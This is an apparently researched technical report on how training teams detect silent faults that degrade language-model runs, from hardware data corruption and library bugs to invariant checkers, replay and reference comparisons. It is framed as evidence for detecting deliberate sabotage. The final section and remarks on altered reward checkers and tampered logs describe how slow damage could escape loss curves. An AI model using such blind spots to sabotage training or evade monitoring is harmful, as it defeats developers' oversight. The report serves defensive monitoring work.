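An average over many benchmarks can hide a large decline in one of them, much as the overall loss can hide a decline on one kind of text. Suppose a suite has 25,000 questions, and 10% of the answers on every benchmark switch between right and wrong from one evaluation to the next. If the score on one benchmark of 1,000 questions falls by 5 points, the combined score falls by 0.2 points, which is about one standard error. The 5-point decline is five standard errors when that benchmark is scored separately.

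Checking every benchmark separately produces more false alarms, so Kübler and colleagues propose testing only the most significant decline. They use simulation to estimate how often chance alone would produce a decline at least that significant somewhere in the suite. For one compressed model, a combined test showed that the overall drop of 0.11 points was not unusual, since chance alone would produce a drop at least that large 21% of the time. Their test of the most significant decline put the figure at 1.4%.

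Neither test helps if the suite has no questions about the damaged ability. The K2 Team trained its models on text in 17 languages, but the eight benchmarks in its mid-training suite are mainly in English, so a decline in another language might not show up. Selecting benchmarks for low noise can widen such gaps. The *Olmo 3* team considered CruxEval, a test of predicting what code will do, a measure of an important and distinct ability, but left it out of its main mid-training average because it was too noisy. The team still tracked CruxEval separately, but only a fairly large decline would stand out from the noise. Held-out loss is the easiest way to cover more domains, because it requires only a sample of text from each one and no written questions.

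### Reinforcement learning

The reward, the score that teams watch during reinforcement learning, is often the share of problems that the model solves. It is harder to forecast than the pre-training loss. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, noted that the field had no forecasting method comparable to those for pre-training. They used more than 400,000 processor-hours to develop one. Their formula describes a curve that rises slowly, then quickly, and finally levels off:

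reward = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the reward at the start, and A is the ceiling the reward approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the reward rises. The researchers fitted this curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the reward over the next 50,000. This worked for stable training recipes, and only after the researchers excluded the earliest part of each run.

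Determining the ceiling was harder than dealing with measurement noise. Khatri and colleagues tested the model on the same 1,000 held-out problems every 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each, so random variation in those attempts contributes a standard error of at most 0.4 points. But while C is much smaller than M, the gain is approximately (A − R₀) × (C/M)^B, so a run with a low ceiling and a small M can follow almost the same early curve as one with a high ceiling and a large M. The runs in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) were too short to determine the ceiling well, so the researchers fitted only the local slope of the curve. They warn that slopes measured very early, or close to the plateau, are less predictable.

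A small numerical fault can lower a model's performance ceiling without stopping the run. In reinforcement learning, one set of processors generates answers and another updates the model, often with different software. The two sets can then calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. When Khatri and colleagues made both sets compute the model's final layer in 32-bit arithmetic, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A team that had never tried this correction could easily have mistaken 0.52 for the limit of its method.

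A rising reward doesn't mean the model is improving overall, either. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model got better while the other got worse. On some tests, especially in mathematics, a model solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer when allowed 1,024 attempts. Forecast accuracy also depended on the training data and the subject tested. A team therefore has to test abilities outside the training domain, but can't treat every decline there as a fault, because healthy runs produce them too.

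The reward is also only as reliable as the program that checks the answers. If someone alters that program, the reward can rise while the model gets worse, and held-out problems scored by the same program will show the same false improvement. To detect this, the team needs a second checker that no person or account with access to the first can change.

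## How long have accidental faults damaged runs unnoticed?

Accidental faults are the nearest available test of whether training teams notice slow damage. Nobody was hiding these faults, and the engineers had every reason to find them, but some still lasted for days or for a large part of a run. One team found its fault only because it was investigating a different problem. Nobody knows when many of the faults began, so few exact detection delays are available.

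### A healthy loss and a damaged model

In 2022, a silent fault damaged BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, for ten days without disturbing its loss. Hugging Face trained the model on 384 processors over three and a half months. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues explain in *Training with Confidence* that the fault was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library.

The software divided most of the model's weights among several processors. A few small layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network and hold less than 1% of the weights, were not worth dividing, so each processor kept a full copy. These copies have to stay identical, so every processor must apply the same update. Because of the bug, only the first processor clipped the gradient for these layers. Whenever clipping took effect, the first copy received a different update from the others, and the copies drifted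 apart.

The loss looked normal because it measured the model while it was still divided among processors. Each processor kept using its own copy, and the rest of the model could adapt to the differences. The harm appears when engineers merge the pieces into one file and have to reconcile the conflicting copies, either at the end of training or when they need to divide the model differently, for example after a processor fails.

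BLOOM's developers noticed the conflict after 10 days, while they were investigating another error. Otherwise, they might not have seen it until the end of training. Dealing with the fault took about as long as noticing it. Jiang and colleagues put the time to diagnose and resolve the problem at 12 days, and they also mention 9 days of work after the discovery to merge the weights and limit the damage.

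The researchers reproduced the bug in a small language model to measure the harm. Merging the copies raised the loss on validation text by 0.014 nats after 2,000 steps and by 0.033 nats, or 3%, after 4,000. On a separate test set, the increases were 0.032 and 0.047 nats. A reference curve would probably not have revealed this fault, because the training loss doesn't include the increase caused by merging. Regular tests of a merged checkpoint would have been more likely to catch it.

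### Faults in shared code

A fault that causes occasional crashes can also be hard to diagnose. OpenAI staff described one in a recorded conversation about training GPT-4.5. The notes in *GPT 4.5* quote a speaker saying that the run crashed once every hundred or thousand steps, which was "very easy to dismiss". The team had several open problems whose symptoms seemed unrelated, and its members voted on the most likely cause. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-written summary of the same conversation, reports that the true cause got the fewest votes. It was a simple summation in PyTorch, an open-source library used in much AI training code.

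The run mostly used custom routines but used PyTorch's for a few rare cases, so it ran code that few other users reach. An engineer found the error by reading that code, and one fix resolved symptoms that had seemed separate. The team could examine when and where a crash happened, which slow degradation would not have allowed, but it still ranked the true cause last. It also had many false alarms to discount, and one speaker estimated that things that looked very bad turned out fine about half the time.

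Another error, which developers found in widely used training code in 2024, caused no crashes. It affected gradient accumulation, a way of training on batches too large for a processor's memory. The program processes the batch one microbatch at a time, adds up the gradients, and only then updates the model. The result should match averaging the loss over all the tokens in the batch at once, but the faulty code averaged the loss within each microbatch and then averaged those averages. Suppose one microbatch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 3.0. The correct loss is 2.9, but the faulty code gives 2.5 because it counts each token in the short microbatch nine times as much as each token in the long one.

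The two calculations agree if every microbatch has the same number of tokens, as is usual in pre-training, so the error matters most in later training on examples of varying length. The loss still falls in that training because the optimizer is minimising a slightly different average, and the loss curve looks normal. Engineers can expose the error by processing the same batch whole and in pieces and comparing the results. The fault affected many projects' runs, so it has no single detection delay.

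Silent faults are still common in training software. In *Plumbline* (2026), Wen, Wang and colleagues describe a system that Amazon uses to check training code, including how the code averages the loss over microbatches. In September and October 2026, they tested three training frameworks with five recent models and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent.

Accidental faults can also begin in almost any part of the system. Jiang and colleagues collected 88 silent errors from public bug reports, discussion forums and accounts by large organisations. Users' own code and the training framework each accounted for 32% of them, mathematical routines and hardware for 12% each, and compilers for 8%. In one case, a program enlarged its training images to about 21 times the intended number of pixels. The loss and accuracy kept changing as usual, but training was much slower. In another, a compiler fault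 stopped the model from updating. That was easy to notice, but without a log of the loss at each step, an engineer couldn't tell when the updates had stopped.

### What faulty chips do to the loss

A chip that makes arithmetic errors can leave the loss curve almost unchanged. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, showed this with 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent data corruption. They trained the same model on each faulty server and on a healthy one. Their software makes all healthy servers produce exactly the same numbers, so any difference came from the faulty hardware.

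On the worst server, nearly 3% of the numbers coming out of the attention layers were wrong. Three other servers made no errors in that test, but their gradients did contain errors. Some numbers were wrong by a factor of several hundred or more. The error in the whole gradient was much smaller, because most numbers were right. Even at the worst step on the worst server, it was only 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient.

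During pre-training, the loss curves from all 15 faulty servers matched the healthy server's, but the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy model's. On one server, the weights were identical until step 450, then began to drift too. This drift is weak evidence of harm. Ma and colleagues found that it happened at a similar rate on most servers, regardless of how often they made errors, and tiny harmless changes to a checkpoint can also make training follow a different path.

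The damage was clearer in fine-tuning, a short period of further training on a specific task. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most results from the faulty servers were about as good as those from the healthy server. On one reading test, however, the loss spiked on several faulty servers. Training usually recovered, but on one server the spike came near the end, and the finished model got every question wrong, while the healthy server's model got 91% right.

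Each model in this experiment trained entirely on one faulty server, which should make errors more visible than in a large run, where most of the gradient comes from healthy machines. But the runs were short, and Ma and colleagues suggest that longer training or larger models might have produced spikes in pre-training as well. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, which also used real faulty hardware, reports that the effect of faults depends strongly on how stable the training is.

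Real faults are hard to control, so other researchers inject artificial ones. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) altered the inputs to matrix multiplications on a single processor. They trained models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, with and without faults, for 10,000 steps each. The faults occurred about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps.

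| Parameters | Healthy loss | Loss with faults | Increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 0.11 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 0.12 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 0.08 |

The damaged models ended at a loss that the healthy ones had reached 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier. The faults therefore wasted 30% to 40% of the run's compute, or about 30 to 40 steps per fault, although they were active in only about 3% of steps. The harm outlasts each fault because the optimizer's running averages carry the bad gradient into later updates. Altenbernd and colleagues made faults far more frequent than in real clusters and placed them where they did the most harm, so these figures show how damage can build up but don't predict how much a real run would suffer.

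Which signals changed depended on where the fault occurred. Errors in the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, mostly had little effect on the final loss, though a few caused brief loss spikes or extreme attention logits. Errors in the backward pass, which computes the gradient, were more harmful. In some of those runs, the gradient norm before clipping jumped from about 2 to 100 or far more, occasionally to infinity. Clipping limited most of the damage, but dividing by an infinite norm turns the whole gradient into zeros, so the work on that batch is lost. In a large run, this would include the work of every healthy processor.

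The size of the parameter update gave an earlier warning than the loss. It jumped immediately after an injected fault, while the loss rose gradually over the following steps and then settled slightly above its previous level. A jump in the gradient norm or the loss was not enough to identify a fault, since both also jump in healthy training.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated faults whose effects fade from faults that do lasting harm. They corrupted the output of one component at a time in two models with about 130 million parameters. For each component, they measured the largest rise in loss at any step and the rise that remained at the end, and compared both with the differences between repeated healthy runs. In the forward pass, faults in many parts of the network caused a large rise that later training mostly corrected. Faults in the queries and keys, from which the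 model calculates its attention logits, barely moved the loss at first but left the largest increase at the end. The final measurement came less than 1,000 steps after the faults began, so it is unclear whether this difference would have lasted through a long run.

The size of a visible disturbance is therefore a poor guide to its importance. A team that investigates only the largest spikes could spend its time on faults that training would have corrected anyway. Xia and colleagues also tested several detectors on two larger models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. When each fault corrupted only a few numbers, the unprotected runs ended with losses 0.023 and 0.017 nats too high. A loss-spike detector reduced the first figure to 0.022 and left the second unchanged. A detector based on Altenbernd and colleagues' measure of update size removed nearly 40% of the excess in both. The researchers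 could measure these differences precisely by comparing the runs with healthy ones from the same checkpoint.

### How often production teams miss them

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has published unusually detailed records of faulty chips in its training clusters. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 graphics processors (GPUs) with confirmed silent data corruption. Ten of them failed tests outside production, and the other 13 were found when they interrupted real training jobs. Some of these 13 caused crashes later in the program, in correct code, and others caused loss spikes.

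In one incident, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in the first two runs, the next two were normal, and several later runs spiked at different steps. This irregularity suggested a hardware fault, since a bug in the code would usually cause failures at the same place. But engineers normally suspected software first, and often spent days or weeks investigating it before they considered a faulty chip.

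Zheng and colleagues also found that monitoring the usual curves, loss and gradient norm, caught only 25% of the GPUs they had confirmed as faulty. In a separate test with injected faults, monitoring the loss detected 16% of the faults, after an average of 127 steps, and monitoring the gradient norm detected 17%, after an average of 109. Those delays are short, but they describe only the faults that were detected, and waiting longer didn't expose the rest.

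One reason is that harmless changes also move the loss. When the researchers changed only the layout of the network connecting the GPUs, numbers were added in a different order, which changed the rounding and therefore the loss. Running a job on a different number of GPUs changed the loss by more than a faulty GPU did. An engineer who reruns a suspicious job on a smaller cluster therefore can't tell from the loss alone whether a hardware fault or the new set-up caused the difference. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, similarly describes loss and gradient norms as "noisy and easily diluted across millions of operations".

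Another ByteDance project gives a better idea of how many faults produce no visible sign. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks some of the calculations while a model trains. Over 35 million GPU-hours, the system found 18 incidents of silent data corruption on 13 GPUs. Only three caused a visible training failure, such as an invalid loss, so a team that relied on visible failures would have missed the other 15.

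A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would take about 146 days to run 35 million GPU-hours, so 18 incidents would mean one every eight days. This is close to Google's estimate of one every week or two during the training of its Gemini models, which Ma and colleagues cite. At ByteDance, incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second as engineers removed faulty GPUs. Lei and colleagues don't measure how much each silent incident harmed the model, and some may have done no lasting damage.

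Testing the chips before a run does not reliably find faulty ones. The same researchers ran the manufacturer's diagnostic tests on eight machines that had made errors in training, and the tests identified only two. These machines had already passed such tests before they entered the cluster, so the tests would catch a larger share of faulty machines in general. But the errors were also erratic. When the researchers trained a small model 50 times with identical settings on one faulty GPU, the loss differed in only one run.

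### How long diagnosis takes

Finding the cause of a failure often takes more than a day, even when engineers know that something has failed. *L4* (2025) examined 428 reports of training failures on one production platform. Diagnosis took 34.7 hours on average, and more than 24 hours in 41.9% of cases. The reports covered only escalated failures, so they probably exclude many problems that engineers solved quickly.

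About 90% of the diagnoses in *L4* relied on information in the training logs, which averaged 17 gigabytes per failure. An engineer investigating slow degradation might have equally large logs but no error message to search for and no definite time to start from. Diagnosing slow damage may therefore take longer than the 34.7-hour average.

In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) show that failures are much faster to diagnose when they produce a useful error message or exit code. They call these failures explicit and the rest implicit. Explicit failures typically took about a minute to detect and between 2 and 15 minutes to locate. One implicit failure, in which communication between processors stopped, took more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. Another, caused by a GPU that made errors only with a particular type of data, took over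 eight hours of stress tests to find.

Wan and colleagues' records cover three months and 778,135 training jobs. Of roughly 55,000 incidents, 11% were implicit: 5,506 jobs that hung, 442 that slowed down and 148 with invalid numbers. They mention unexpected changes in a run's progress as a kind of implicit failure, but their table has no category for a run that slowly degraded and whose only symptom was a higher loss than it should have had.

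The same symptom can also have several causes. In a month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, 62 failed because a program tried to access memory it wasn't allowed to access. Infrastructure caused 21 of these failures and users' code caused 41. Engineers also stopped jobs 9,582 times over the three months to change the code or data. If trouble begins after such a restart, the cause could be the change or any machine that joined the job at the same time.

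Rerunning the training until a fault recurs takes a great deal of compute when the fault is rare. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a faulty GPU visibly affects the loss in one step in 1,000, diagnosing it this way takes 29% as much compute as the full run. At one step in 10,000, it takes nearly three times as much as the full run. ByteDance has since cut diagnosis time from days to under an hour with a tool that compares the calculations themselves, but engineers start it only after something looks wrong.

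The table lists these cases and the two faults already described in the Celerity and SmolLM3 runs. A dash means the cited accounts give no figure.

| Case | Fault | First visible sign | Time to notice | Time to find the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B | Copies of small layers drifted apart | Conflicting copies, seen during another investigation | 10 days | 12 days, including the repair |
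| Celerity | Numerical error in the loss routine | Late rise in the loss | About 30% of the run | – |
| SmolLM3 | Processors shared a random seed | Test scores below an older model's | About 9% of the planned run | Within a day, including the repair |
| GPT-4.5 | Error in a rarely used PyTorch summation | Occasional crashes and other symptoms | – | – |
| Gradient accumulation, many runs | Wrong weighting of tokens | Different loss when the same batch is processed whole | – | – |
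| Faulty GPUs at ByteDance | Wrong arithmetic | Crashes, invalid numbers or loss spikes | – | Often days or weeks |

SmolLM3's developers diagnosed their fault the fastest, helped by the comparison with an older model. BLOOM's conflicting copies were direct evidence of a fault, but its developers had to repair a partly trained model instead of starting again.

### How far accidents resemble sabotage

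Accidental faults should be easier to find than sabotage, because nobody designs them to escape detection. Many of the faults above caused crashes, invalid numbers or loss spikes, which an attacker would try to avoid. But an accidental fault can waste more compute in a day than an attacker would risk, because an attacker who fears discovery has to limit the damage. Zheng and colleagues found that once a GPU starts making errors, it usually makes more over time and may eventually fail altogether.

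Published cases are also a biased sample, since somebody eventually found every one of them. Jiang and colleagues included an error in their collection only if its cause was clear and the report was well documented. Faults that lasted to the end of a run and left a slightly worse model are the least likely to meet that standard, and they most resemble successful slow degradation. Many hardware faults may go unnoticed, since 15 of the 18 ByteDance incidents produced no visible failure. That count is also incomplete, because Lei and colleagues later found another faulty GPU, whose error had occurred in a part of the model that their system didn't check.

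If an accidental fault doesn't show in the usual curves, a deliberate change that leaves the same traces won't show either. But a team that finds its accidents quickly can't assume that it would find sabotage as quickly. It also can't estimate a typical detection delay from these cases, because only three of them have a known starting point, and the unmeasured delays are probably longer.

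## Which checks find faults that the curves miss?

The loss combines the results of very many calculations, so errors in a few of them barely change it. A check on a single calculation can be exact. The copies of BLOOM's small layers should have been identical at every step, so a program that compared them could have raised an alarm at the first difference, even if nobody knew what the loss should be. A rule like this that must hold at every step of correct training is called a training invariant. Where no such rule exists, engineers can calculate the run's numbers separately and compare the results.

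### Rules learned from healthy runs

Jiang and colleagues studied 88 silent errors and used what they learned to build TrainCheck, a program that finds such rules automatically and tests them while a model trains. Many of the errors took effect early in training but went unnoticed for a long time, and most produced a model that was wrong or worse than it should have been. Developers can miss even a visible symptom. Jiang and colleagues cite BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, whose loss stopped improving for seven days before a developer noticed.

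The errors in users' own code included both mistakes and poor choices. A typical mistake was forgetting to clear the previous step's gradients before computing new ones. A typical poor choice was an unsuitable loss function. TrainCheck looks only for mistakes, and derives its rules from short runs of programs that engineers already trust:

1. It records the function calls in each run and the state of the model and optimizer.
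2. It proposes candidate rules from five templates. For example, two values must be equal, certain calls must happen in a fixed order, or an optimizer step must change the parameters.
3. It tests each candidate against the records and notes where the rule held and where it failed.
4. It looks for a condition that separates the successes from the failures. If it finds none, it drops the candidate.

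The last step is essential for catching a fault like BLOOM's. In a healthy run, most of the weights on two processors differ, because each processor holds a different part of the model. A candidate rule that weights must match failed 38 times for every time it held, so a filter based on success rates would have discarded it. TrainCheck found that the rule held only for layers that are copied in full to each processor, and applied it only to those layers. It inferred the rule from a run on two processors, although BLOOM trained on 384. When the researchers reproduced the bug, the faulty clipping began in the second training step, and TrainCheck reported it in the third.

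TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 reproduced real errors within one step of the fault becoming active. In 10 of those 18 cases, the violated rule also identified the exact cause. Several detectors that watched the loss, accuracy and gradient norm together found only two errors, both extreme cases in which the model had stopped learning.

TrainCheck may find a smaller share of unfamiliar faults. The researchers designed its templates after studying errors of this kind, and six of the 20 test errors came from that study. To catch a fault, TrainCheck also needs trusted programs that use the feature that fails. With rules learned from five general tutorials, it found an average of 76% of the detectable errors. One error involved mixture-of-experts training, which appeared in only one of the 15 tutorials available for that library.

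Both errors it missed lay outside the main training calculation. One made the program miscalculate the total number of steps and stop early, although every step it ran was correct. The other corrupted the saved checkpoint.

TrainCheck's false-alarm rate on programs without known bugs stayed below 2% when it had learned from five or six examples. But one real fault led it to report 100 violations, only 52 of which were genuine. Checking 100 rules usually slowed training by less than 2%, but these tests ran on at most eight processors, so the slowdown on a large cluster is unknown.

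TrainCheck also reads only the Python part of a training program, so it can't look inside the low-level routines that do much of the arithmetic, such as the one that contained the Celerity fault. To save space, it stores a short fingerprint of each array instead of the numbers in it. Fingerprints show whether two copies are equal, but not whether their values are sensible.

### Comparison with a single-processor version

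Numerical errors that break no general rule may still show up in a comparison with a simpler program. Splitting a model among many processors takes complicated code, while a version for one processor is easier to get right. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TTrace*, describe a system that runs both versions for a single training step and compares their intermediate results. (They are a different team from TrainCheck's.)

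Two correct versions rarely match exactly, because they add numbers in different orders and computers round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. TTrace therefore has to distinguish rounding from real errors, which it does as follows:

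1. It runs the single-processor version twice, the second time with random changes to the input about as large as one rounding error. The differences between these runs show how far rounding alone can move each intermediate result, and so set a threshold for each.
2. It gives the single-processor and many-processor versions identical parameters and data, and runs one step of each.
3. It reassembles the pieces from the different processors and compares each result A from the single-processor version with its counterpart B:

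difference = ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖

4. It reports every difference above its threshold. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
5. To locate the fault, it feeds each component the same input in both versions, so that an error in one component can't spread to the next.

The researchers show mathematically that, if no layer greatly amplifies small changes, the expected rounding difference in the layers' outputs grows only in proportion to the number of layers. In the two cases they plotted, the bugs caused differences about 100 times the basic rounding error of the number format, while the differences from correct code stayed close to that error.

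In the main TTrace example, the program selected the wrong word vectors when several processors shared the table that held them. The loss took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3% from that of a healthy run. TTrace found the bug in one step, which took 54 seconds. The error was large in the first few layers, but the later layers, which were correct, reduced it, which helps explain why the loss changed so little. Even the slow change in the loss was useful only because the researchers had a healthy run for comparison.

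TTrace detected all 11 known bugs reproduced from Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework, and a companion library. It also found three new bugs, which NVIDIA confirmed. Two of them affected the same type of small layer as the BLOOM fault.

The comparison requires a version of the model that fits on one processor, so a team training a very large model would have to test a smaller one built from the same code. A pass applies only to the tested model and configuration, so it is only weak evidence against faults that appear only at full size or after many steps. The comparison also won't reveal a mistake in code that both versions share, because the mistake affects both.

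### Independent references for each stage

Plumbline, the Amazon system described by Wen and colleagues, reduces the risk of shared mistakes by taking its references from outside the code under test. These include the official files of a released model, formulas with known answers, and recalculations in higher precision.

Many of Plumbline's checks require an exact match. One compares every processed training example with a version built from the model's official template. Another fills all parameters with invalid numbers before loading a checkpoint, so that any parameter that fails to load stands out. A third saves the run, reloads it, and compares every bit of its state. Plumbline also recomputes the loss and the parameter update to confirm that they follow from the recipe's settings.

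The gradient can't match exactly, so the system compares it with the gradient from an independent implementation of the model, separately for each group of layers:

error = ‖gradient − reference gradient‖ / ‖reference gradient‖

A group fails if this error is more than four times the larger of two noise floors. One is the difference between two runs of the unchanged recipe, and the other is the difference between running the reference in 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. If these were 0.5% and 1%, the group would fail at an error above 4%.

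The margin around this limit is narrow. In steps without a known defect, the error reached at most 3.44 times the noise floor, while in defective steps that failed the check it was at least 4.35 times. A limit of 3 would have caused at least one false alarm. The 4.35 figure leaves out any defective steps that passed, so it doesn't show how many faults the rule misses. As a safeguard, when the tolerance of an approximate check could hide a fault, Plumbline plants that fault in a copy of the input, and the check passes only if it detects the planted fault.

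Plumbline also checks whole runs. It runs the complete recipe on a small dataset and then for 100 steps on each of three typical workloads. A run passes if it follows its recipe and remains stable. Of the 61 problems Plumbline found, 32 were silent, and at least 16 of those were in runs that passed the whole-run checks. The checks on individual stages and gradients were the first to find 29 of the silent problems. The whole-run checks were the first to find only one, although they were good at finding crashes and stalls.

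Some of the silent faults were large. In one configuration, rounding erased the update to 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed, yet the loss looked normal. In another, a set of weights received eight times the correct gradient. The code that loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b swapped the rows and columns of a matrix in each of the model's 32 experts. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the run passed because the loss then fell. An engineer who knew the correct starting loss would have seen the problem immediately.

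Wen and colleagues tested further training of released models on at most 16 servers, not the pre-training of a new model. A company that designs its own model has no official release to compare with, so it would need to write and maintain a second implementation for comparison. Even a released model may lack a suitable reference, as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did, and the gradient check therefore produced no result for its layers. That check also covers only a model's first few layers, for one step.

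### Replaying the run bit for bit

Engineers can check a fully reproducible run by repeating part of it. They restart from a checkpoint with the same data and random numbers, and every result should match the original to the last bit. This approach, called deterministic training, requires the software to use the same routines and add numbers in the same order each time.

Zheng and colleagues report that deterministic training changed the time per step at ByteDance by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. The time per step doesn't include the work of rewriting routines whose results depended on timing. Zhou and colleagues, some of whom also work at ByteDance, consider complete determinism too costly for most production systems, and control only the main sources of variation when they compare runs.

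Zheng and colleagues' system, SDCHunter, uses replay to find faulty chips. After an alert, it splits the cluster in half, gives both halves the same data, and compares fingerprints of the numbers that pass between stages of the model. A mismatch identifies a suspicious group of machines, usually after fewer than 100 replayed steps. Engineers remove the group and resume training within an hour, and a more detailed replay elsewhere finds the faulty chip within another hour. Searching in two stages saves time because fingerprinting the output of every routine added 684% to the running time, while checking only the communication between processors added 4.3%.

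In tests with injected faults, SDCHunter caught 91% of them after an average of three steps, compared with 16% for loss monitoring. On real chips with confirmed faults, it found all of them. SDCHunter needs at least one half of the cluster to be healthy. If the halves disagree and it is unclear which is wrong, it adds a third group of machines.

SDCHunter runs only after an alert, so it speeds up diagnosis but not detection. A team could also replay part of the run on a schedule. If a run completes 5,000 steps a day, replaying 100 steps a day would add at least 2% to its compute. *SCOUT* (2026) describes replay inside a live job, where a clean result also certifies a checkpoint as safe for recovery, which would help a team decide how far to roll back.

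Replaying the same code can't reveal an ordinary bug or damaged training data, because either one affects both runs in the same way. To find a software fault, the team needs to compare the run with one that uses a different version of the code, such as an older release. Zhou and colleagues designed OpGuard for that comparison. It records fingerprints of the inputs and outputs of the model's main operations, aligns the records of the two runs, and reports the first operation whose results differ.

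One of their cases shows why the first difference is valuable. An alert on the gradient norm interrupted a run on about a thousand processors after more than 3,000 steps. Experts spent five days changing settings and repeating experiments without progress. The cause was a timing error that occasionally corrupted a few rows of the table of word vectors. The loss first departed from that of a healthy run at step 3,081, by only 0.00001 nats. OpGuard has helped diagnose 20 production problems and reduced the typical diagnosis time from days to minutes.

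The two versions can differ in their code, but they must be meant to perform the same calculation. Zhou and colleagues aligned runs that were several code changes apart, and runs from different training frameworks. A deliberate improvement to the model also creates a mismatch, and an engineer then has to decide whether the change was legitimate.

### Comparing settings with an approved recipe

A learning rate can be valid but poorly chosen. The optimizer applies it correctly at every step, so it breaks no training invariant. Both versions that TTrace compares use it, so their results agree. A replay reproduces its effects exactly. To detect such a setting, a team needs an approved recipe, which is a reviewed record of what the settings should be.

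The recipe should cover the learning rate at each step, the batch size, the weight decay, the clipping limit, the data mixture and the software versions. Fingerprints of the data files would show whether somebody had replaced the contents but kept the file names. Most of these comparisons need no statistics or healthy reference run, because a setting either matches the recipe or doesn't.

A monitor should compare the approved schedule with the values the optimizer actually uses, because these can differ from the values in the configuration file. Wen and colleagues found five silent problems in which a resumed run differed from its checkpoint, including errors in the learning-rate schedule and the position in the data. In one case, the resumed run lost the optimizer's step count, although the configuration file could have been correct throughout. The loss then differed by up to 3.7% from that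 of an uninterrupted run, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%. Checking the values in use would also catch the TrainCheck error that stopped training early, since the number of steps was not the one the user had asked for.

Teams often have good reasons to depart from an approved recipe, as the K2 Team did with its learning rate in *K2-V2*, so the record has to include each approved change and the step at which it took effect. A mismatch between the run and the record then means that a change lacks approval. The comparison won't reveal a poor recipe or a bad change that somebody approved, because the run will still match the record. No published study measures how many faults this comparison catches.

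### Cost, coverage and speed

| Check | When it runs | Reported cost | Coverage | Speed | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrainCheck | During training | Usually under 2% of running time | 18 of 20 reproduced errors | Within one step | Poor settings and faults inside low-level routines |
| TTrace | Before launch | 54 seconds in one example | 11 known and 3 new bugs | One step | Mistakes that both versions share |
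| Plumbline | Before launch | – | 61 problems, 32 of them silent | One step for gradients, 100 for each typical workload | Parts without a trusted reference |
| SDCHunter | After an alert | Under 0.01% for deterministic training, under 4% during replay | All confirmed faulty chips and 91% of injected faults | 3 steps on average for injected faults | Software faults and bad data |
| OpGuard | Mainly after an alert | – | 20 production problems | Minutes to diagnose | Faults in both runs |
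| Approved recipe | At launch and during training | – | – | – | A poor recipe |

The coverage figures are not comparable. TrainCheck's researchers knew of all 20 errors before the test, so they could count the misses. Nobody knows how many problems Plumbline missed in the models it examined. SDCHunter's perfect score on real hardware applies only to chips whose faults engineers had confirmed.

### Why a check before launch is not enough

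The fastest checks test a model before training starts, but they cannot find many faults. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) describes a set of 18 checks that typically takes one second on a single batch. The checks caught 78% of the bugs that Gwardys planted in unfamiliar models. But only three of the 18 real errors in TrainCheck's public collection were of a kind that a test of the model alone could find. Most of the others arose in distributed training, compilers or frameworks.

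The result of a check at launch also becomes outdated. Engineers often change code and settings during training, as shown by the thousands of manual interruptions that Wan and colleagues recorded. Hardware changes too. Zheng and colleagues found only 25% of their faulty chips in tests before deployment, and 40% after about a year of use.

According to *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* (2026), engineers can modify a production job only at permitted points, such as checkpoint boundaries or restarts after a failure. Software changes usually enter at these points, so they are natural times to repeat the short checks and compare the settings with the approved recipe. A one-minute check repeated at 40 restarts would take 40 minutes in total.

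Checks at restarts would still miss a chip that fails between restarts, or a change to data that the program reads during training. A team can catch some of these faults by testing training invariants continuously, replaying short stretches of the run, and verifying each data file's fingerprint when the program opens it. All of these checks are reliable only if nobody has tampered with them or their references.

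## What changes when the fault is deliberate?

When a fault is deliberate, the attacker chooses its size and where it appears, and may also alter the logs that would reveal the damage. But an attacker who keeps the damage too small for anyone to notice may achieve very little.

### The case that monitoring is enough

Unlike a backdoor, which can stay dormant until someone enters its trigger phrase, a general loss of ability shows up whenever anyone tests the model. Banerjee and Aarne therefore expect performance monitoring and benchmarks to catch model sabotage. Ambitious attackers would have the hardest time avoiding detection. To set a company back by six months, they would have to make the new model about as weak as one the company could have trained six months earlier, and the company probably still has such a model for comparison.

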